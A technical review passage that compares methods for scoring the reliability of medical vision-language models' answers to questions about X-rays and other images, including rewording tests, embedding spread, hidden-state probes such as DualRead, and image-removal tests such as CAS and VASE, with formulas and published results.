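The study tested five configurations: MedGemma-4B, two versions of it trained to answer rewordings consistently, the radiology model LLaVA-Rad, and a version of LLaVA-Rad trained the same way. The yes/no questions came from two collections of chest X-rays, with 98 from MIMIC-CXR in Boston and 861 from PadChest in Spain. Each question had five rewordings. LLaVA-Rad gave usable results on 78 of the MIMIC-CXR questions and 732 of the PadChest questions. Here the flip rate is the share of questions on which at least one rewording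 changed the answer.

| Model | MIMIC-CXR: flip rate | MIMIC-CXR: Dangerous | PadChest: flip rate | PadChest: Dangerous | PadChest: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 42.9% | 25.5% | 81.7% | 9.1% | 42.3% |
| MedGemma-4B, five layers trained | 20.4% | 58.2% | 43.6% | 53.8% | 71.7% |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers trained | 4.1% | 78.6% | 23.8% | 60.7% | 41.5% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 30.8% | 65.4% | 1.5% | 98.5% | 82.6% |
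| LLaVA-Rad, trained | 21.8% | 56.4% | 25.4% | 44.7% | 61.7% |

LLaVA-Rad's results on PadChest are the clearest example of misleading agreement. The model had the lowest flip rate and the highest accuracy, but none of its answers fell into the Ideal group. Because 81% of the PadChest questions have the answer "yes", a model that always answered "yes" would be about as accurate without using the image. PSF-Med excludes LLaVA-Rad's PadChest results because the model kept answering "yes".

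Across the ten combinations of model and dataset, flip rate and Dangerous share correlated at −0.89. This follows partly from the definition, since only answers that never flip can count as Dangerous. At a flip rate of 81.7%, the Dangerous share cannot exceed 18.3%. The effect of the training is better evidence of a link, at least for MedGemma. After training, its flips on MIMIC-CXR nearly vanished and its Dangerous share tripled. Training had the opposite effect on LLaVA-Rad on PadChest, where the model flipped more often and depended more on the image.

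The label "Dangerous" also covers many harmless answers. A model that read every X-ray perfectly but guessed "yes" whenever the image was missing would give the same answer with and without the image on 81% of PadChest questions, and all of those answers would count as Dangerous. On MIMIC-CXR, where about half of the answers are "yes", the share would be about half. Only shares well above these levels suggest that a model makes little use of the image. Examples are LLaVA-Rad's 98.5% on PadChest and the fully trained MedGemma's 78.6% on MIMIC-CXR.

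An answer classified as "Ideal" can still be wrong. On PadChest, at most 26.1% of any model's Ideal answers were correct, compared with 54.7% to 99.6% of its Dangerous ones. When the image changed a model's answer on this dataset, it usually made the answer worse. A hospital would still need labelled cases to find out how often answers are correct, because the classification only shows what they depend on.

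Two further checks support the classification. Replacing the image with a black one left 97% to 100% of Dangerous answers unchanged. Replacing it with a random patient's X-ray left 78% to 97% of them unchanged, compared with 26% to 77% of Ideal answers. Dangerous answers also had lower entropy on average than Fragile ones, so they would tend to pass a confidence threshold. When a Dangerous answer is wrong, repeating or rewording the question will not reveal the error.

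### An eye chart, and agreement between models

Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) show the same problem in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, using a task with no doubt about the right answer. They gave Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini eye charts designed for people who can't read letters, each made of 61 Es that point left, right, up or down. On four of the charts, every E points the same way. They called a reading of one of these four charts consistent if the model reported the same direction for every E.

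In its faster mode, Gemini was consistent in 96% of readings on the four charts whose letters all faced the same way, but its accuracy on those charts averaged at most 28%. It read the right-facing chart well, but scored 11.0% on the left-facing chart, 1.4% on the downward one and 0% on the upward one. Its overall accuracy was 43.0%, which includes two charts with mixed directions, on which it did better.

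This agreement is within one image rather than among repeated samples, and a model could reach it by noticing that the letters look alike and copying its first reading. Reading an eye chart is also very different from diagnosing a scan. Still, a consistency check would have passed the least accurate of the eight combinations of model and mode.

Asking a different model may expose errors that repeating the question to the same model cannot. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had made that error in every sample. On the eye charts, how often each model agreed with the majority of all the readings had a correlation of 0.998 with its accuracy. That correlation is across eight combinations of model and mode, each of which helped form the majority, so it doesn't show that any single majority answer is right.

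A second model helps more when its mistakes differ from the first model's. In their faster modes, when the models misread a letter, Claude usually read it as pointing down and Gemini as pointing right, so comparing their answers would have exposed many of the errors. Grok also usually misread letters as pointing right, so it would have agreed with Gemini on the wrong answer wherever both misread the same letter that way.

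## Similarity in feature space and readings of internal states

Semantic entropy and majority votes both require deciding whether two answers mean the same thing. This is easy for "yes" and "no" but awkward for "small effusion" and "fluid at the left lung base", which overlap without being equivalent. Embeddings avoid this decision by representing each answer as a vector, so that similarity can be measured as the distance between vectors.

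An embedding is a vector, often of several hundred numbers, that represents a text or an image. A trained network called an encoder produces embeddings and should give similar items vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Three confidence signals use embeddings, and they are easy to confuse because each one comes down to a distance.

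| Signal | What it compares | What a bad score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Answer spread | Several answers to one question with each other | The model gives answers with different meanings |
| Case distance | A new case with known cases | The case is unusual |
| Image–answer match | The image with the text of the answer | The text does not describe the image |

### The spread of sampled answers

Let *u*₁ to *u*ₙ be the embeddings of *N* sampled answers, each scaled to length 1, and let *ū* be their average. The covariance matrix Σ of these vectors has the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal, and the sum of that diagonal is its trace. EigenEmbed uses the trace as an uncertainty score:

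$$\text{EigenEmbed}=\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|u_i-\bar u\|_2^2=1-\|\bar u\|_2^2$$

If all the answers are identical, their average also has length 1 and the score is 0. If they point in opposite directions and cancel out, the average is zero and the score reaches its maximum of 1. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Distance Is All You Need*, proposed the radial dispersion score (RDS) because it can keep rising after EigenEmbed has reached this limit:

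$$\text{RDS}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|u_i-\bar u\|_1$$

The subscript 1 means that the distance is the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate.

Here is an example with two coordinates. Two X-rays both show pneumonia, and a model gives ten answers about each.

| | First X-ray | Second X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Ten, in two wordings of "effusion" | Seven "pneumonia", three "effusion" |
| Directions of the vectors | Five at +10°, five at −10° | Seven at 0°, three at 90° |
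| Most common answer | Wrong | Right |
| EigenEmbed | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| RDS | 1.7 | 8.4 |

Both scores indicate much more confidence in the wrong answer because the wrong answers are close together. Using distances between answers instead of groups does not help catch errors that a model repeats in every sample.

Distances can also hide contradictions between answers. Suppose five of the answers about the first X-ray had been "effusion" and the other five "no effusion", and the encoder had placed the two phrases 20° apart because they share a word. EigenEmbed would still be 0.03, although the model contradicted itself in half of its answers. Semantic entropy would be 0.69, the highest possible value for two groups. *When to Trust the Answer* (Carlini, Pierantozzi and colleagues, 2025) notes that embeddings may fail to separate short answers that share words, and many answers in medical VQA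 are short.

Whether the method works can depend on the encoder. Fazla and colleagues first used the same general-purpose encoder as Nguyen and colleagues, and EigenEmbed's AUROC was between 46.9% and 52.9% for 11 of their 12 models. Switching to a biomedical encoder raised the AUROC for every model, by up to 13.4 points. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), which applies the trace to ordinary question answering, also suggests using a specialized encoder for specialized subjects.

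The choice between EigenEmbed and RDS matters less. On text-only science and arithmetic questions, Nguyen and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 78.9% for RDS, 77.6% for EigenEmbed and 69.7% for semantic entropy. On the clinical images, the two embedding scores were within half a point of each other for all 12 models. RDS also depends on the orientation of the axes, which is arbitrary. Rotating all the vectors for the second X-ray by 45° preserves the angles between them and leaves EigenEmbed at 0.42, but lowers RDS from 8.4 to 5.9.

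A related score, EigenScore, measures the spread of the model's own internal vectors instead of using a separate encoder. Nguyen and colleagues define it as the trace of the vectors' covariance matrix, whereas *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation* (2024) defines it as the logarithm of the determinant, after adding a small constant to the diagonal. The trace is the same whether answers have a variance of 0.42 in one direction or 0.21 in each of two directions, but the log-determinant is much higher in the second case. A hospital comparing published EigenScore results would need to check which formula each paper used.

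### Weighting answers by relevance

Answers can also agree with each other without addressing the question. In a surgical example from Carlini and colleagues, a model was asked where a pair of forceps was and replied with what the forceps were doing. Their method, Question-Aligned Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy (QA-SNNE), gives less weight to such answers.

It builds on an earlier score, SNNE, which compares every pair of sampled answers. If *S*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of answers *i* and *j*, and τ is a constant that controls how much differences in similarity matter, then:

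$$\text{SNNE}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j\ne i}\exp\left(\frac{S_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

More similar answers give a lower score, which means less uncertainty. QA-SNNE first gives each answer a relevance score *a*ᵢ, converts these scores into weights that add up to 1, and multiplies each similarity by the weights of both answers:

$$w_i=\frac{\exp(\beta a_i)}{\sum_k\exp(\beta a_k)},\qquad S^{\text{QA}}_{ij}=w_i\,S_{ij}\,w_j$$

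With β at its default of 10, an answer with a relevance of 0.5 gets about a twentieth of the weight of one with a relevance of 0.8. Similarity between answers is measured by word overlap. For relevance, the researchers tried three measures: the cosine between the embeddings of the question and the answer, an entailment model, which judges whether one text implies the other, and a cross-encoder, which reads the question and answer together.

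The weights depend only on differences in relevance among the answers, so samples that are all equally irrelevant get the same weights as samples that are all equally relevant. QA-SNNE can therefore give less weight to a few irrelevant answers, but its weights cannot show when a model misunderstands the question in the same way every time. Relevant answers can also be wrong, since "left" and "right" are equally relevant to a question about which lung has collapsed.

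Carlini and colleagues tested five models on 2,754 image–question pairs from videos of kidney surgery. They then rewrote the 35 distinct questions in the wording a surgeon might use and tested the models again on the same images. A third test used 4,766 question–answer pairs about pituitary surgery. They computed each uncertainty score from 20 sampled answers. The table gives the published AUROCs averaged over the five models.

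| Method | Kidney surgery, original wording | Kidney surgery, reworded | Pituitary surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.674 | 0.579 | 0.742 |
| SNNE | 0.709 | 0.675 | 0.770 |
| QA-SNNE, embedding | 0.726 | 0.668 | 0.797 |
| QA-SNNE, entailment | 0.623 | 0.547 | 0.597 |
| QA-SNNE, cross-encoder | 0.719 | 0.602 | 0.623 |

Only the embedding version beat plain SNNE overall, by about 0.01, winning in nine of the 15 combinations of model and test. The gains of 15% and 21% that the paper highlights come from the cross-encoder version on the original questions, where its AUROC was 0.789 for Llama 3.2 and 0.794 for Qwen2.5. After the rewording, which the method is meant to handle, the same version scored 0.528 and 0.540.

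The entailment version scored much higher in another test, where it had to flag wrong answers using a fixed threshold. On the reworded questions, its accuracy was 93% to 98% for the three models not trained on surgery, most likely because almost all of the answers counted as wrong and the method flagged almost all of them. Its AUROC for those models was only 0.511 to 0.598, so it barely separated their right answers from their wrong ones.

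The labels are a further weakness, because the researchers counted an answer as correct if its word-overlap score with the reference was at least 0.5. If the reference is "large needle driver is located at right top", then "large needle driver is located at left bottom" shares six of its eight words in order and scores 0.75, so it counts as correct. Answers to a different question, such as the one about the forceps, share fewer words and count as wrong. These labels favor a method that looks for irrelevant answers, and they provide little evidence of whether it would catch an instrument reported in the wrong place.

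### Distance from known cases

A hospital could also ask whether a new case resembles the ones on which a model has worked well. The simplest measure is the distance from the new case's embedding *x* to the nearest known case *x*ⱼ. Mahalanobis distance instead measures how far *x* is from the average μ of the known cases, and uses their covariance matrix Σ to allow for how much they vary in each direction:

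$$d_{\text{NN}}(x)=\min_j\|x-x_j\|_2,\qquad d_{\text{M}}(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

Suppose the known cases vary along two uncorrelated coordinates, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A new case that differs from the average by two units along only the first coordinate has a Mahalanobis distance of 1, which is ordinary. If it differs by two units along only the second, the distance is 4, which is very unusual.

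Most of the evidence comes from research on detecting unfamiliar inputs, not from VQA. According to the survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), Mahalanobis distance tends to detect changes of context well but does poorly with changes of meaning, such as a new kind of disease. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) found that, outside medicine, the method also often missed unfamiliar inputs that resembled the known ones. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (2023) used chest X-rays with hand-labelled pacemakers and other devices, and found that no single layer of a network was best for detecting every kind of unfamiliar image.

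A chest X-ray with a small nodule can look almost identical to thousands of normal ones, so its distance from them in feature space would be low even if the model missed the nodule. An image-only distance also gives every question about an image the same score, so it could not show which of SLAKE's roughly 11 answers per image to check. This kind of distance is better suited to catching a knee X-ray sent to a system meant for chests.

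Few published studies test case distance as a confidence score for medical VQA, so its value there is largely unknown.

### Match between the image and the answer

Checking an answer against its image requires a pair of encoders that maps both to vectors in the same space. CLIP-style models train such a pair so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. The confidence score would be the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the answer's.

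The difficulty with "effusion" and "no effusion" also applies here, because both phrases may be close to the same X-ray in feature space. One vector for the whole image may also contain little information about a small lesion. An answer such as "yes" must be combined with the question into a full statement before it describes anything.

Direct tests of this score in medical VQA are scarce too. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests CLEAR, a more elaborate detector that also aims to check text against the image. For chest X-ray reports written by Qwen-VL, CLEAR had an AUROC of 68.4%, compared with 62.5% for an earlier detector. Its results on VQA were more mixed, which the paper attributes to the short answers.

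### Training a probe on hidden states

As a model processes an image and a question, each layer produces a vector for every token, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that uses these vectors to predict whether the answer is right. Training one takes four steps:

1. The model answers a few thousand questions with known answers.
2. Researchers save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token for each answer.
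3. They label each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. They train the classifier to predict the label from the hidden state.

The simplest probe multiplies each number in the hidden state *h* by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

$$p(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^{\top}h+b)}}$$

Probes differ mainly in their input. SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell introduced for text-only models in 2023, uses the hidden state of the last token at a chosen layer. InternalInspector uses attention and feed-forward activations from all layers. CCPS slightly perturbs the final hidden states and measures how the model's output changes, assuming that a correct answer should be more stable. BICR, designed for VLMs, compares hidden states from the real image and from a black one. All four learn from answers labelled right or wrong and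 output a confidence score.

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan et al., 2026) compared hidden states with attention maps, which show the parts of an image the model weights most heavily, in three open-weight VLMs using everyday photographs. On yes/no questions about whether an object was present, a linear probe on a single hidden state had an AUROC above 0.95 for two of the models. The sharpness of the attention map had almost no correlation with correctness, although covering the most-attended 30% of the image lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points. If the same holds for medical images, a heat map concentrated on one part of an X-ray is not a reason to trust the answer.

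*HARMONY* (Mushtaq, Fabian and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on pathology images. Its method feeds the question, the answer, the token probabilities and the hidden states into a 113-million-parameter network. On PathVQA, with answers from LLaVA-13B, this network reached an AUROC of 97.3%. A simpler probe on hidden states reached 96.5%, and the average token probability, which needs no training, reached 82.4%.

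These are by far the highest figures for any signal on PathVQA so far, but hidden states may not be the reason. LARS, a trained score that uses token probabilities without hidden states, reached 96.9%. All three trained scores were also fitted to PathVQA's own training questions. Models usually do much better on its yes/no questions than on its open-ended ones, so a classifier can score much higher just by telling the two types apart.

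Probes also need labelled answers. On everyday photographs, HARMONY needed about 2,000 to match the average token probability and about 6,000 to beat the other trained scores. Its AUROC also depended on the layer used, and for LLaVA-7B it was 84.0% with the 16th of 32 layers and 81.0% with the last. A hospital would need a new probe for each model and access to the model's internal states, which commercial models do not usually provide.

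### How DualRead works

*Separating Capability from Confidence* introduced the probe DualRead in September 2026. The researchers first trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-VL-2B and MedGemma1.5-4B, on SLAKE's training questions. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The training raised accuracy on the test questions from 44% to 64% for Qwen and from 48% to 68% for MedGemma, but it made their stated confidence uninformative. In one run, Qwen's stated confidence was 100% for 1,060 of the 1,061 test answers, and MedGemma's was 100% for all of them.

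DualRead leaves the trained model and its answers unchanged. After the model answers, the researchers feed the image, question and answer back through it once and collect final-layer hidden states at two points.

The first is just before the model writes anything. The model's internal state at that point contains information about the image and question but not the answer, so a small network can use it to estimate only how likely the model is to answer correctly.

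The second is just after the answer is complete. A linear classifier estimates correctness from the hidden state at that point, and another adjusts the estimate using the image. The adjustment starts with an average of the hidden states of the image tokens, *v*ⱼ, weighted by their similarity to the average hidden state of the answer, *h*:

$$\alpha_j=\frac{\exp(\cos(h,v_j)/0.1)}{\sum_k\exp(\cos(h,v_k)/0.1)},\qquad e=\sum_j\alpha_j v_j$$

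An image token with a cosine of 0.4 gets about seven times the weight of one with a cosine of 0.2. The classifier then receives *e*, the plain average of the image tokens, and the coordinate-wise product and absolute difference of *h* and *e*. The method thus uses the model's own vectors to compare the image with the answer, and the classifier learns from labelled examples what a good match looks like.

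Each moment thus produces one probability. The researchers rescale both on separate images from SLAKE's training set and average them as log-odds:

$$p=\sigma\left(\tfrac12\log\frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}+\tfrac12\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}}\right)$$

Here σ converts log-odds back into a probability. Estimates of 0.9 before and 0.6 after give a final confidence of 0.79.

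### DualRead on familiar and unfamiliar data

The researchers tested DualRead on SLAKE's test questions and, without retraining it, on 4,584 questions from six other medical datasets. The table gives AUROC, averaged over three training runs. All the confidence scores it compares were computed for the same answers.

| Score | Qwen, SLAKE | Qwen, six others | MedGemma, SLAKE | MedGemma, six others |
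|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.535 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.502 |
| P(True) | 0.609 | 0.555 | 0.574 | 0.594 |
| SAPLMA | 0.942 | 0.697 | 0.942 | 0.687 |
| BICR | 0.934 | 0.644 | 0.930 | 0.635 |
| DualRead | 0.952 | 0.666 | 0.947 | 0.647 |

On SLAKE, all three probes are far better than asking the model. They also beat agreement among eight sampled answers, which had an AUROC of 0.831 for Qwen and 0.740 for MedGemma and took much more computation. DualRead beats the older and simpler SAPLMA by only 0.010 for Qwen and 0.005 for MedGemma. Its first reading, taken before the model answers, had an AUROC of 0.926 for Qwen and 0.914 for MedGemma on its own, so information about which questions are hard for the model is enough for most of the ranking.

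Performance fell sharply on the other datasets, where SAPLMA did better than DualRead for both models. DualRead's calibration also worsened, and its expected calibration error for Qwen rose from 0.031 to an average of 0.217.

DualRead's results on VQA-RAD are weaker than they appear. Qwen answered 64% of closed-ended questions correctly but only 16% of open-ended ones, and MedGemma answered 72% and 15%. A rule that gave every closed-ended question a higher score than every open-ended one would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.73 for Qwen and 0.77 for MedGemma. DualRead's AUROCs were 0.731 and 0.754 across all questions, and 0.641 and 0.617 among closed-ended questions alone.

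The same rule would reach only about 0.66 and 0.63 on SLAKE, so question type alone does not explain DualRead's success there. But DualRead's ability to pick out errors largely failed to carry over to VQA-RAD, another set of short questions about radiology images. On VQA-RAD's open-ended questions, 7.1% of all Qwen's answers were wrong with a confidence of at least 0.9, compared with 0.5% on SLAKE's.

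### Whether confidence follows the image

A probe could rank answers well by recognizing hard questions while making little use of the image. To check for this, the researchers introduced a measure called Counterfactual Confidence Grounding AUC (CCG-AUC). They replace each image with another real image for which the same question has a different correct answer, and have the model answer again. For example, they might ask whether there is an effusion, first with an X-ray that shows one and then with an X-ray that doesn't.

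The measure uses only the cases where the model was right about the original image and wrong about the replacement. If *E* is the set of these cases, and *c* and *c*′ are the confidence scores with the original and replacement images:

$$\text{CCG-AUC}=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i\in E}\left(\mathbf 1[c_i>c'_i]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[c_i=c'_i]\right)$$

A value of 1 means that confidence always fell when the new image made the model wrong, and 0.5 is what a score unrelated to the change would get. The "natural" version includes all such cases. The "strict" version keeps only those where the model gave the same answer both times, such as "yes" to both X-rays, so that a change in the final answer cannot explain the change in confidence. The results on SLAKE were:

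| Score | Qwen, natural | Qwen, strict | MedGemma, natural | MedGemma, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.516 | 0.507 | 0.503 | 0.504 |
| SAPLMA | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| BICR | 0.723 | 0.705 | 0.801 | 0.804 |
| DualRead | 0.784 | 0.738 | 0.819 | 0.786 |

Stated confidence hardly changed with the image, but the readings from all three probes did change. The strict figures are the most informative because the question and the final answer stay the same. The model's written reasoning can still differ, so the image may affect confidence through that text as well as directly.

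The strict figures are less favorable to DualRead than its AUROC of about 0.95. When the question and answer were fixed and only the image determined which answer was right, DualRead gave the wrong answer the higher score in roughly a quarter of cases. A radiologist who reads many X-rays for the same finding faces a similar situation, because the question stays the same and the confidence score is useful only if it distinguishes one image from another.

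Each SLAKE figure comes from a small group of cases. For Qwen, an average of 110 cases from about 60 images qualified for the natural version and 75 for the strict one. On three of the other datasets (VQA-RAD, PathVQA and VQA-Med-2019), DualRead's strict CCG-AUC averaged 0.561 for Qwen and 0.683 for MedGemma, with standard deviations of about 0.1 between training runs. Qwen's average is too close to 0.5 to show that its confidence still followed the image.

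## Testing whether the answer depends on the image

CCG-AUC requires a second image for which the correct answer is known to be different, so it can test a confidence score but cannot produce one for a new patient. A hospital can run a simpler test using only the patient's own image, by asking the model the same question with the image removed or degraded and checking whether confidence in the original answer falls. If the model's confidence in a pneumothorax is as high with a black square as with the X-ray, the answer probably doesn't depend on the X-ray.

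*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) calls a model visually reliant if its answer changes when the image is missing or uninformative. It compares the real image with a blank one, the same pixels in random order, no image, and a different image that looks similar. However, *Seeing without Looking* (2026) found that an answer can stay the same after the model's internal support for the correct answer has weakened considerably. The methods below therefore use probabilities or repeated answers instead of checking only the final answer.

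### Wrong answers that survive without the image

In *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what they call stable wrongness, where a wrong yes/no answer stays confident and repeatable even when the image is missing or belongs to another case. They tested seven open-weight models on yes/no questions from VQA-RAD, SLAKE and VQA-Med-2019, giving 21 model-dataset combinations. Each model answered with the real image, with no image, with a black image, and with a random image from the same test set. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option. The table gives averages over all 21 combinations.

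| Input | Accuracy | Confidence | "Yes" answers | Same answer as with the real image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | 0.762 | 0.871 | 48.7% | – |
| No image | 0.544 | 0.790 | 49.6% | 60.4% |
| Black image | 0.540 | 0.794 | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Random image | 0.560 | 0.901 | 29.4% | 61.9% |

With a random image, accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, but confidence rose slightly. If a hospital attached the wrong patient's scan to a question, staff could not detect the mistake from the model's confidence.

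Some of this confidence may be reasonable. VQA-RAD and SLAKE cover several body regions, so a question about the lungs could be paired with a brain scan. "No" would then be a fair answer about the image shown, but would count as an error if the original answer was "yes". The drop in "yes" answers fits this explanation.

We can also use the averages to work out how often wrong answers stayed the same when a random image replaced the real one, because a yes/no answer that changes must go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Out of every 100 answers, about 47 were right with both images, 29 were right only with the real one, nine were right only with the random one, and 15 were wrong with both. About 62% of the answers that were wrong with the real image therefore stayed the same, but so did about 62% of the right ones. Two unrelated sets of answers with these shares of "yes" would agree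 about half the time. Some errors do persist when the image changes, but an answer's staying the same does not show whether it is wrong.

### Counterfactual Answer Sensitivity

Wu and colleagues' method, Counterfactual Answer Sensitivity (CAS), measures how far the probabilities move as well as whether the answer changes:

1. The model computes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from the real image. The more probable one is its answer, *ŷ*, and the other is the opposite answer, *ȳ*.
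2. It computes both probabilities again with four altered inputs: no image, a black image, a noisy image and a blurred image.
3. For each altered input *c*, the method calculates a support shift *a* and a margin shift *b*.
4. A logistic regression converts a summary of these shifts into a risk that the answer is wrong.

If *p*₀ is a probability with the real image and *p*_c is the same probability with the altered input, then:

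$$a_c=\log\frac{p_c(\hat y)}{p_0(\hat y)},\qquad b_c=\log\frac{p_c(\hat y)}{p_c(\bar y)}-\log\frac{p_0(\hat y)}{p_0(\bar y)}$$

The support shift is negative when the answer becomes less probable without a proper image. The margin shift measures how much of the answer's lead over its opposite disappears. Here are three examples in which the model answers "yes" and then receives a black image:

| Case | "Yes" with the X-ray | "Yes" with a black image | Support shift | Margin shift |
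|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence comes from the X-ray | 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.46 | −2.54 |
| Confidence survives without it | 0.95 | 0.93 | −0.02 | −0.36 |
| The model was unsure anyway | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.18 | −0.41 |

The regression uses nine numbers. Six are the mean, highest and lowest values of each of the two shifts over the four altered inputs. The other three are the mean and highest probability of the original answer over those inputs, and the share of those inputs that left the answer unchanged. The researchers trained the regression on answers labelled right or wrong and tested it on held-out answers.

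| Score | AUROC | Coverage at 5% risk | Coverage at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of sampled answers | 0.555 | 0.037 | 0.142 |
| P(True) | 0.616 | 0.205 | 0.312 |
| CAS | 0.736 | 0.319 | 0.496 |

With an error limit of 10%, a hospital could accept about half of the answers using CAS, compared with one in seven using semantic entropy. As in the brain MRI test, these shares assume a threshold chosen on the test answers.

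CAS also had a higher AUROC in all 21 combinations than the best version of hallucination-aware calibration, which builds on agreement among samples. The average gain was 0.150, but the 95% interval for the gain included zero in seven combinations, including all three with MedGemma-4B. CAS found errors that the other method missed. Among the answers that hallucination-aware calibration rated as safer, 31.8% of those that CAS rated as riskier were wrong, compared with 11.1% of the rest.

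CAS has an advantage in the comparison because it learns from labelled answers, whereas semantic entropy and P(True) do not. A hospital would need to label its own answers to use CAS, and the study does not test whether a regression trained on one dataset works on another. On VQA-Med-2019, each model had only 64 answers for both training and testing. CAS covers only yes/no questions, because the margin shift requires a single opposite answer.

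It is also unclear how much of CAS's performance comes from the altered images. The margin shift alone reached an AUROC of 0.711, the support shift 0.605, and the share of unchanged answers only 0.538. The fifth of answers that CAS rated riskiest stayed the same under 51.0% of the alterations, compared with 61.3% for the safest fifth, which is the reverse of what the simple idea predicts.

The third example in the table of shifts suggests a reason. A model that is unsure from the start has little margin to lose, so the margin shift partly measures ordinary confidence. The margin fell by an average of 7.6 in the safest fifth of answers and 1.1 in the riskiest. With the altered inputs, the answer's average probability was fairly close to one half in both groups (0.597 and 0.521), so the models had probably been much more confident about the safest answers when they had the real image. The simplest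 check would be to test the ordinary yes/no probability, but Wu and colleagues list no result for it.

### Comparing groups of free-text answers

*Vision-Amplified Semantic Entropy for Hallucination Detection in Medical Visual Question Answering* (Liao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a score for free-text answers, known as VASE. The model answers the question ten times, each from a slightly cropped, rotated, shifted or brightened version of the image, and then ten more times from a version with added noise. A language model groups all the answers by meaning.

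Let *P* be the probabilities of the groups with the mild changes, and *P*′ their probabilities with the noise. With the default settings, VASE is the entropy of

$$Q=\operatorname{softmax}(2P-P')$$

Softmax turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The subtraction is meant to reduce the weight of answers that the model also gives when it can hardly see the image. Suppose a model is asked for the main abnormality on an X-ray, and the shares of its answers serve as probabilities:

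| Answers after mild changes | Answers after noise | Semantic entropy | VASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 effusion, 1 pneumonia | 9 effusion, 1 pneumonia | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| 9 effusion, 1 pneumonia | 5 effusion, 5 pneumonia | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 10 effusion | 10 pneumonia | 0 | 0.19 |
| 10 effusion | 10 effusion | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows work as intended, because "effusion" gets a lower uncertainty when noise weakens the model's support for it. The last two rows do the opposite. Like semantic entropy, VASE is zero when all the answers agree, so it assigns the lowest uncertainty to an error that the model repeats despite the noise.

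Liao and colleagues tested VASE on VQA-RAD and on MIMIC-Diff-VQA, a set of chest X-ray questions, using the models CheXagent and LLaVA-Med. On open-ended questions, VASE's AUROC was 0.011 to 0.035 higher than semantic entropy's. One conference reviewer considered the improvement too small. Another pointed out that a good image encoder should tolerate mild changes to the image, so a weak response to them would not prove that a model relies on the text.

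The noise may also be too weak. Asadi and colleagues compared the log-probabilities that four medical models gave with real images and with images altered as in VASE. For three of the models, the correlation between the two was above 0.99. If a model can still extract nearly all the information from the altered image, the comparison shows little about whether its answer depends on the image.

*VIHD* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead hides part of the image inside the model. It first finds the block of consecutive layers, half the model's total, that gives the most attention to the image. As the model writes each token, *VIHD* masks the 10% of image tokens that receive the most attention in those layers. It collects ten answers with masking and ten without. If the two sets are nearly the same, it averages their probabilities; otherwise it subtracts one set's probabilities from the other's,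 as VASE does. The score is the entropy of the result.

Averaged across VQA-RAD, SLAKE and VQA-Med-2019, VIHD's AUROC was 0.086 higher than VASE's with the model Hulu-4B and 0.032 higher with Lingshu-7B. VIHD took about as long as VASE (11.59 and 11.55 seconds per question, respectively). On VQA-RAD, masking the most-attended tokens gave a score 0.074 higher than masking random ones.

The results for Hulu-4B raise a question about what VIHD detects. RadFlag, which counts how many ordinary samples agree with the original answer, had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 for this model on every test. That would happen if the samples always agreed. VIHD's signal would then have to come from the masked answers, and a changed answer would raise the uncertainty, as in the last two rows of the example. VIHD would therefore treat an answer as more reliable if it stayed the same under masking, whereas CAS is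 based on the idea that an answer is less reliable if it stays the same without the image.

### Scoring one answer with and without the image

Asadi and colleagues' method, Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain (CEBaG), needs no repeated answers. The model writes one answer and then scores that fixed text twice, with the image and without it. Scoring takes less computation than writing because the model does not have to generate the tokens one at a time. If *L* is the number of tokens in the answer *r*, *v* is the image and *q* is the question:

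$$G=\log P(r\mid v,q)-\log P(r\mid q),\qquad \text{CEBaG}=\sigma\left(1+\frac{|G|}{L}\right)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the tokens' log-probabilities with the image, so it is high when the model gives some tokens a high probability and others a low one. If an answer has five tokens and the image raises its log-probability by 1, |*G*|/*L* is 0.2 and the risk score is 20% higher than σ. The increase would be the same if the image lowered the log-probability by 1, because the formula uses the absolute value of *G*.

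Asadi and colleagues always count a large effect of the image against the answer, reasoning that it can mean the model has difficulty reconciling the image with its prior predictions. But they also describe false answers as weakly sensitive to the image, which would call for counting a small effect against the answer instead.

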